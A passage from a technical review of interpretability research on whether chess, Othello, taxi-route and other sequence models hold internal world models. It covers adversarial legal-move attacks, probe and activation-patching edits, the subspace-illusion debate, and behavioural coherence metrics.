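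$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence that leaves at least one legal move. A single counterexample refutes soundness. The definition doesn't require the network to give every legal move some probability, a goal that is unattainable from samples alone even for some simple formal languages.

Soundness is a much stricter standard than using a board. A network could track every piece perfectly and still be unsound because it learned the castling rule slightly wrong.

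They trained 24 transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contained, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen had used. Half the networks learned to predict the next token, and half learned to give equal probability to all the legal continuations. Half of each group also trained jointly with a linear board probe, which trained the network to make the board easy for the probe to read.

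On ordinary test games, 99.75% to 99.98% of the moves chosen by the networks trained on the three largest datasets were legal. The network trained to predict the next token of Lichess games chose legal moves 99.85% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would still make at least one illegal move in about 5% of games in which it made 35 moves.

In the attacks, the network plays black and the attacker plays white, using only legal moves. Each game starts from the first ten moves of a training game. The strongest attacker, the Illegal Move Oracle, looks one move ahead. For each of its own legal moves $a$, it computes

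$$f(a) = \max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the network gives to reply $b$. It then plays the move after which some illegal reply is most probable. The table shows how often each attacker made three next-token setups fail, in per cent. Balogh and Jelasity report the approximate values as differences from the results after random openings.

| How the attacker chooses its move | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on Lichess games | Trained on Lichess games, after 60 random moves |
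|---|---|---|---|
| The legal move the network finds most probable | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| A random legal move | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| The legal move the network finds least probable | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| The move that most misleads the board probe | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| Illegal Move Oracle | 97.2 | 38 to 39 | 86.4 |

None of the 24 networks is sound, and against most of them at least one attacker succeeded nearly every time. The Lichess network looks robust after familiar openings but not after random ones. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it concentrates its predictions on good moves, which keeps the game close to its training data. They take its failures after random openings as a sign that it has not learned the abstract rules. Any world model it has is therefore probably local.

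Some of the failures have little to do with the board. An attack also succeeds when the network wrongly predicts that the game is over. When the attacker played the most probable moves, the Lichess network predicted a false ending in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0%. About 70% of its training games had stopped early, usually because a player resigned, so predicting an early end may be a reasonable guess about human behaviour. That can't fully explain the false endings, because the oracle also forced them in half of its games against the network trained on 10 million random games, none of which ended early.

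Many networks, especially those trained to predict all the legal continuations, also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity infer that these networks do not use an abstract board independent of the game's length. But the GPT-2 design they used learns a separate vector for each position in the input, and training never adjusted the vectors beyond that limit, so a network with a good board could fail there too. They trained another 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently, and some of these continued to predict legal moves past the limit. In other respects, the LLaMA networks were even less sound than the GPT-2 ones.

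The types of error don't settle whether the network's internal board is at fault. Moving a piece that doesn't exist, or one that belongs to the opponent, clearly suggests a wrong board. Two other types were always among the most common: moving a piece that had no legal move, for instance because it was blocked, and miscellaneous violations such as jumping over pieces or castling illegally. Either could come from a wrong board or from a correct board combined with imperfect knowledge of the rules.

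### Attacking the board that the probe reads

The disagreement with Karvonen comes from the probe experiments. Balogh and Jelasity attached a linear probe to the last layer of each network. In the next-token Lichess network, the probe classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, and 91.8% excluding those it correctly read as empty.

One attacker, the Board State Oracle, chooses the legal move that maximizes the error of a probe trained to read the board from the network. Its moves made the probes much less accurate. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, it should then have played illegal moves. But this attacker made the Lichess network play an illegal move in only about 6% of games, fewer than an attacker playing at random.

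Balogh and Jelasity then checked how many of the illegal moves made under this attack would have been legal on the board that the probe read. A high share would suggest that a wrong board had misled the network. The share was 19.3% for the Lichess network and 2.3% with a jointly trained probe, so most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the move predictor's loss and the probe's loss with respect to the last-layer vector $x$. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ would most increase that loss. The average cosine distance between the two gradients ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the networks, where 1 means that they are at right angles. They conclude that moves and board occupy independent parts of the representation.

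Joint training gave a similar result. It raised the Lichess probe's accuracy to nearly 100%, but the share of legal moves in ordinary games went from 99.85% to 99.83%, and the Illegal Move Oracle's success rate fell only to about 35%. The benefit was larger after 60 random moves, where a random attacker's success rate fell from 49.5% to 34.3%. So training the network to represent the board in a form that a probe can read may help somewhat in unfamiliar positions.

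### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

All of these tests used the last layer, after which the network only converts its vector into scores. That step is too simple to work out legal moves from a board, which may also be why edits to the single-layer Othello network failed. A network that uses a board must therefore do so in earlier layers, and the board that remains in the last layer may be a leftover. This is an inference about the 2026 networks, but Karvonen's 8-layer network shows the same pattern. When Karvonen edited only one layer at a time, the share of moves that were legal on the altered board was:

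| Layer edited | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Without an edit, the figure was 41.0%. An edit at layer 5 works well, but the same kind of edit at the last layer has almost no effect. Anyone who tested only the last layer would have concluded that this network ignores its board.

Results from the Othello networks support the same conclusion, since edits to their last layers also failed. In *MetaOthello*, the rotation between notations succeeded at the first seven layers but worked at the eighth only early in the game. This support is weak because *MetaOthello* suggests that a single rotation fitted to all layers suits the specialised later ones less well.

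The gradients also need not mean what Balogh and Jelasity take them to mean. Leaving aside some rescaling, the move scores are $Ux$ and the probe's scores are $Wx$, for two fixed matrices $U$ and $W$. The gradients are then

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{move}} = U^\top (p - y), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{board}} = W^\top (q - z)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities and $y$ and $z$ the correct answers. Suppose the middle layers work out the legal moves from the board and write the results along the rows of $U$, while the board itself remains along the rows of $W$, at right angles to them. The gradients will then be exactly perpendicular, even though every move came from the board.

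The average could also hide a connection. If the two gradients pointed the same way in half the positions and opposite ways in the other half, their average cosine distance would still be 1. A direct edit avoids both problems because it measures the effect on the moves.

The illegal moves that the probe's board ruled out are also weaker evidence than they appear that the network doesn't use the board. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and suppose that the network's final vector contains $Z$. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$, which is either −2 or −1. It therefore always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z = 1$, while a probe on the final vector is always right. Yet the score for answer 1 depends on $Z$. Similarly, a chess network might lower the score of an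 illegal move because of what is on the board, but not by enough to avoid playing it.

The Board State Oracle's weakness may have other explanations. Its objective is to increase the probe's error over all 64 squares, many of which may not matter for the next move. It may also find positions that confuse the probe while the network's later layers still receive the information needed to choose a legal move. And if the last layer comes too late for the board to affect the move, joint training of a last-layer probe should do little to improve legality. Nobody has tested these explanations on the 2026 networks.

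### Edits in a similar network

Differences in the data can't explain much of the disagreement, because one of the 2026 datasets was Karvonen's own collection. The notation does differ, since Balogh and Jelasity wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, such as g1 and f3, and named a piece only when a pawn was promoted. In Karvonen's notation, the N in "Nf3" stands for knight. If anything, using only squares should make an internal board more useful, because the network has to remember which piece is on g1.

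Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited a network much closer to those of Balogh and Jelasity, with the same GPT-2 design (12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors) and nearly the same tokens. They trained it on 94 million Lichess games and then, like Karvonen, deleted the piece it was about to move from its internal representation. Across nearly 500,000 edits of different kinds, they measured the total probability the network gave to tokens that could form part of a legal move. Deleting the piece raised the probability on tokens for moves legal on the altered board from about 0.41 to 0.89.

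Adding random vectors of the same length as the probe edits left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, whereas the probe edits left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not only on its size.

One example from Davis and colleagues avoids the loophole in the deletion test. After white's pawn moved to e4 and black's to d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the black pawn. They then edited the internal board so that black's pawn was back on d7 and another black pawn had moved from e7 to e5. On this board, the white pawn on e4 is blocked and has nothing to capture. The network now gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to moving the one on e4. The edit changed only black pieces, so it could not have worked by deleting the white pawn. This is a single position, but it is a more direct test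 of whether the network uses the board than the large-scale figures are.

Probe accuracy in this network peaked at 95% around layers 7 and 8 and was still 93 to 94% in the last four layers. In the preprint, Davis and colleagues report that edits worked best at layers earlier than the ones where probes were most accurate, and that editing deeper layers made the output less legal. The introduction to the published version omits this comparison. If the comparison holds, it matches Karvonen's single-layer results.

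They also ran a kind of invariance test, comparing activations after different move sequences that lead to the same position. These activations were more alike than those for unrelated positions, and the difference in average cosine similarity grew from 0.04 at the input to 0.70 at the last layer. Some of this difference would be expected even if the model had no internal board, because sequences that reach the same position usually share many moves and come from the same stage of the game.

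### Middle-layer edits in the 2026 networks

Deleting pieces from the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would settle the question. The experiment is practical because *chess-models* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) includes all 48 networks and 24 of their probes. Those probes read the last layer, so researchers would have to train new ones for the other layers, preferably with separate probes for each player's moves.

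If the networks use their boards, edits in the middle layers should make most of the networks' moves legal on the altered board, random vectors of the same length should have little effect, and edits at the last layer should do almost nothing. If the middle-layer edits also failed, despite accurate probes and a range of edit strengths, the claim that these boards play no causal role would be much stronger. Given the results of Karvonen and of Davis and colleagues, the middle-layer edits will probably work on the Lichess network trained on next tokens. Those results are weaker evidence about the networks trained on random games or on all the legal continuations.

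The same probes could show why the Illegal Move Oracle works. Researchers could take positions in which it forces an illegal move and check whether the board probed from the middle layers is wrong. If it is, and correcting it removes the illegal move, the wrong board caused the error, which is the evidence that Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires. If the board is already right, the error comes from how the later layers apply the rules. Repeating this after random openings would show whether the Lichess network's illegal moves there come from a wrong board or occur despite a correct one.

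## Edits that change the output for the wrong reason

In the Othello and chess experiments, an edit counts as successful when the network's moves fit the altered board. But an output can fit an altered state even if the edit worked through a pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use. This risk is greatest when researchers search for an edit by its effect on the output, because the search can select any edit that produces the desired output, regardless of how it does so.

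### Copying a state from one run to another

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching that tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then repeat the base run with some activations copied from the source run. In the corridor, the base walk might end in room 2 and the source walk in room 4. If the copied activations hold the room number, R should disappear from the network's list of legal steps, just as it would if someone changed the room variable from 2 to 4 in a program that tracks the walker. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

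The result depends on which activations the researchers copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and answers yes if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is always correct. Take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source. An algorithm that took its first input from the source would now answer yes. Copying $h_1$ from the source gives a total of $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network answers no. It does store the first input, but the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees and spread each one over both neurons. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the total is 1.88 and the answer is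 yes.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. If $R$ is the rotation and $D$ picks out the coordinates to copy, the edited activation is

$$h' = R^\top\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the output after copying matches the algorithm's. The remaining coordinates can hold other variables. They can also hold activity that has no effect on the output, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes.

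Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which holds when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The search found separate subspaces for the two inner comparisons, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. The search also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. The subspace it found there seemed to represent the relation between the two words, but Geiger and colleagues could split it into one part for each word's identity. They therefore could not tell from the perfect score whether the model had worked out the relation at that point or only stored the two words.

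### The subspace illusion

A more serious problem arises when the search combines two unrelated directions. Suppose that $h_1$ tracks a property but nothing later in the network reads it, while $h_2$ affects the output but stays at 0 on every real input. Copying along a single direction $v$ of length 1 changes the base activation to

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

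Let the source activation $(h_1, h_2)$ be $(1,0)$, the base $(0,0)$ and $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is 0, so copying the source's component into the base gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the output is $2h_2$, it rises to 1, although it is 0 in both unedited runs. This happens because the edit turns the difference in $h_1$ between the runs into a change in $h_2$. Copying either coordinate alone would have left the output at 0, since the output doesn't depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the same in both runs.

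Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. They built a toy network in which an illusory edit produces the same output as a real one. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying $h_3$ from the source gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Copying along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and the same output, even though $h_3$, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed.

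This can happen in real transformers. The MLP in each layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations therefore cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and break off where the other belongs. For example, GPT-2 Small correctly completes "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream just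 after it. They then copied the activation along each direction from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong name.

They measured how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it. They also repeated each edit without the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation. Every part of the residual stream can affect later computation, so for edits to the residual stream they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

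| Activations copied | Reduction in preference (%) | Wrong name chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual direction, ignored part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot affect the output is removed, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues tested all the directions on new names and sentence templates, so the MLP direction isn't simply an artefact of memorised examples. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests such directions do not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

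They found the same pattern with facts in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Copying activations along one MLP direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores or copied the whole MLP activation. They also showed that a popular method for rewriting facts in a model's weights is roughly equivalent to such an edit. This may explain why other researchers could rewrite facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

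### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction may well have an ignored part. Their main example is $h_3$ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. The output weights are $(0,2,1)$, so the direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into a part that the output ignores, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a part that affects it, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, an edit that uses only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so by that test even this faithful direction would be an illusion.

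The 20% figure holds only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as copying along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, the full effect, so rescaling removes the shortfall, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make the shortfall worse. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't separate the two directions in the toy network, because the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves a remainder along the same line and also passes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the directions is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles.

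The reply also criticises the evidence from real models. Wu and colleagues consider an edit that changes the answer only 4% of the time a failure to find anything, and note that preference can fall sharply while behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size could together change the answer. In the experiment on facts, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this fitting may produce a direction that only returns the source's answer.

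The two groups agree on more than their dispute over the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran the search, it reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the position of the names. The most useful check for finding where a network keeps a state is the comparison with patching the whole MLP. Patching the whole MLP copies a combination of activations that occurred in a real run, and the comparison would have exposed the MLP direction without anyone having to decide what counts as an illusion. It could still mislead if the MLP contained two signals that normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely.

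This problem should affect the Othello and chess edits less. Most of them act on the residual stream, and most use probes trained only to read the board. Including a dormant direction wouldn't help such a probe identify pieces.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and reflections. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

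- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means, roughly, that the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can work out what the algorithm's variables should be. The third means that the map can also find activations that make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm would give after the edit. The perfect match therefore comes from the map and isn't evidence of how the network solves the task. Pimentel and colleagues had raised a similar problem for probes, since even an encrypted sentence contains all the information about its grammar.

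The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could. They used the same kind of name-completion task with Pythia, a family of language models, and an algorithm with one inner variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size. The map could also match the two smallest models to the algorithm, even though they never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

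Restricting the map to linear functions made the test informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself. It could also miss a state that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complex to let the map be.

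Testing on new data is another safeguard. The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so held-out tests can expose a map that has memorised its examples. Some of the nonlinear maps did generalise to ordinary test data, however. The later Othello edits do well by this standard, since they add a fixed vector for each square and also work on boards that no game can reach.

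### Completeness and selectivity

An edit may also change too little of its target or too much of everything else. Canby, Davies and colleagues measure these two faults separately in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They train validation probes on different data from the probes that guide the edit, then compare the validation probes' outputs before and after the edit.

Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target. If the edit is meant to change "singular" to "plural", completeness is the average probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards. Selectivity measures how well other properties survive. If $P$ and $\hat P$ are the probe's probabilities for another property before and after the edit, then

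$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(P, \hat P)}{m}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between them and $m$ is the largest distance possible. (This is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe, which compares real and random labels.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no reliability.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT fills in the verb. The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of the nearby noun, "keys". The table gives each method's scores in the last layer at its most reliable setting.

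| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets a new value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient descent against a nonlinear probe (three methods) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Linear, erases the value (INLP, used in amnesic probing) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear, erases the value (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep brought this close to zero at most settings. Since there were only two forms, BERT was then nearly always choosing the form for the opposite number, as expected if it uses the subject's number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three measures to LLaMA and Pythia models.

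AlterRep and INLP use the same linear classifiers, so their scores differ because of how they use those classifiers to edit activations. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing a subject's number produces activations that match no real sentence, because every English subject is either singular or plural. The validation probes are then applied to activations unlike any they were trained on. This is a reason to prefer edits that give a state a new value, such as a different piece on a square, over edits that delete the value.

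High reliability doesn't rule out the subspace illusion. In the two-neuron example, a validation probe would have learned nothing about $h_2$, because $h_2$ never varies in the probe's training data, so the probe could miss the change that moves the output. Selectivity also covers only the properties researchers choose to check, and they checked only one in this experiment.

### Controls for a convincing edit

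In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to set out what each kind of evidence allows a researcher to claim. Their example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests. A probe can show that refusal is readable from a layer. An edit can show that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work on new kinds of request. Joshi and colleagues consider third-level claims, about what an unobserved edit would have done to a particular input, largely unverifiable without further supervision.

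They recommend stating which quantity an experiment measures, which edits the claim covers and which explanations the evidence does not rule out. If two properties always change together in the data, researchers cannot tell from an experiment which of them a direction represents.

Controls rule out some explanations. In the corridor, suppose the walker is in room 2, where both steps are legal, and the edit is meant to make the model represent the walker as being in room 4.

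| Control | Expected result in the corridor | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No change: run the procedure with an edit of zero | L and R both stay legal | The procedure or the scoring produces the effect |
| Random direction of the same length | L and R both stay legal | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Wrong target: edit to room 1 instead | L disappears and R stays | Any edit to the room number would remove R |
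| Side effects | L stays legal, and probes for other properties give the same readings | The edit damages more than the room number |
| Persistence: add a real L afterwards | Both steps are legal in room 3, whereas without the edit only R would be legal in room 1 | The edit changes one output but not the state that the network carries forward |

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) applied all of these controls to a learned simulator, a network trained to predict how two objects move and collide. The simulator is a world model in the stronger sense because it repeatedly updates its own state, a vector of 192 numbers. They wanted to change one object's velocity with a single edit to that vector. From training examples, they found four directions that captured the difference between runs with and without such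 a change. A simple formula then determined how far to move along each direction, given the objects' current state and the requested velocity.

After the edit, the simulator ran for 12 steps with no new observations or further corrections. The edited runs followed the intended paths and passed the comparisons with no edit, random edits and wrong targets. The method also worked in at least two of three newly trained networks, as required by the criteria Liu and Chen had set in advance. Edits to position failed the checks for specificity, so the result covers only velocity. The simulator had also trained on examples with altered velocities, which may have made it easier to edit. Liu and Chen do not claim that four numbers make up its whole state, since the effect of an edit soon spread through the rest of the vector.

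In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of an edit persists in three simulators that predict images or game states, each on three tasks. They replaced an activation with the one the simulator would have computed from the real observation. In one simulator of the platform game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. In all nine combinations of simulator and task, the replacement improved later predictions on average, but in five of them the gain shrank over time.

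Ten methods that had to work out the correction without the real observation did much worse, and many of their effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A version of Liu and Chen's method changed later accuracy by between −0.10 and +1.09 percentage points, so its success with two colliding objects did not carry over well. The replacements showed that the simulators could use a good correction, but the methods rarely found one.

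To trace how the lasting effects travelled, Yao and colleagues reset one part of the simulator's state at a time to its unedited value after an edit and measured how much of the gain disappeared. The effect passed through the latest generated image in one simulator, through an internal memory in another, and through both in the third. A transformer that reads a list of moves can use the original list at every step. If the effect of an edit fades in such a model, that is evidence against a stored state that it updates move by move, but the model could still be computing the board afresh each time.

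## Taxi routes and planetary orbits as tests of a coherent world model

Editing a network requires access to its activations and a good guess about how it stores the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that requires neither. The test compares the sequences to which a model gives non-negligible probability with the sequences that are legal in the world, and counts the world as recovered if the two sets are the same. Much of the later dispute arises because this test defines a world model by outputs, whereas Li and colleagues define it by what the activations contain.

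### When two histories lead to the same state

In the original four-room corridor, the walks R and RLR both end in room 2, so the same further walks are legal after both. Rooms 2 and 3 allow the same next steps but not the same longer walks, because RR is legal from room 2, but from room 3 the second R runs into the wall.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, extends this to any world that a machine with finitely many states can track. In the smallest such machine, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

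Checking only the next step can therefore miss serious faults. A model that perfectly predicted the legal next steps after every history would have recovered the whole world, but it may recover very little if its predictions are only nearly perfect. In a corridor of 1,000 rooms, a predictor that always allows both L and R is right in 998 of them without tracking the walker. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a version of Connect-4 whose columns hold 1,000 discs.

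They therefore use longer continuations. The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at the last step. For rooms 2 and 3, it includes RR and LRRR. A model's boundary between any two histories is the set of continuations that it accepts after the first history but rejects after the second only because of the last step. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

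The **compression** test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The test samples 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model accepts them after the other. The model fails on that pair if it rejects even one step of any continuation.

For **distinction**, they take histories that lead to different states. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the continuations that are legal from the two states, $\hat L_1$ and $\hat L_2$ those the model accepts after the two histories, and $B$ and $\hat B$ the true boundary and the model's. With $\setminus$ meaning "but not in", the two scores are

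$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (\hat L_1 \setminus \hat L_2)|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap (L_1 \setminus L_2)|}{|\hat B|}$$

The predictor that always allows both steps treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression but a recall of 0. A predictor that treated every history as a separate state would fail on compression.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these metrics to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route consists of an origin, a destination, compass directions such as N or SW, and a marker for arrival. One model learned from the shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest paths on maps with random traffic delays, and a third from 91 million random walks. In this world, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

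| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models did very well on the usual tests. The first also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of endpoints. But the models trained on shortest paths did badly on all the new metrics, and the random-walk model failed the compression test about half the time.

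To show what such failures mean, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and adds real streets wherever a route is legal. When the model makes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds a false street, choosing the one that lets the rest of the route continue for longest. The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that head east, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one. The model's errors are therefore not purely random, though they could still come from a systematic difficulty in locating the taxi on a good map.

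Detours show a practical cost. At each step, with some fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. The share of valid routes was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
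| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When they always chose the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's success at the 75% rate fell to 0.51.

The random-walk model is the fairest test. A model trained only on shortest paths can be expected to reject legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the distinction metrics count those rejections as errors. The shortest-path model's collapse under detours is harder to explain by its training, because after a detour it only has to find a legal way back.

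Compression is also a very strict measure. Testing 30 continuations of 40 steps involves 1,200 checks, so if the checks were independent, a failure rate of 0.06% per step would make roughly half the pairs fail. The scores also depend on the acceptance threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes the models coherent, and the random-walk model's recall does fall to 0.11 at a threshold of one in a million. But at one in 10,000, the model scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall, so it is much closer to the true map than a compression score of 0.50 suggests.

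In Othello, the same metrics largely agree with the evidence from probes and edits. The original network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When 10% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games remained valid, compared with only 5% of the championship network's. So behavioural tests can support the claim that a network has a world model as well as count against it.

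### Learning a new task from a few examples

The 2024 metrics apply to a model that has finished learning. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model learns something new. If a model organises its inputs by their true state, a little further training (fine-tuning) on a task that depends only on the state should lead it to treat other inputs in the same state alike. This test is called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network's own weights and measures its predictions.

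One of their worlds is almost the corridor, with five rooms and an extra step for staying put. They gave each room a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 walks marked with the label of the final room. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the room in which walk $x$ ends and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label the model predicts after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

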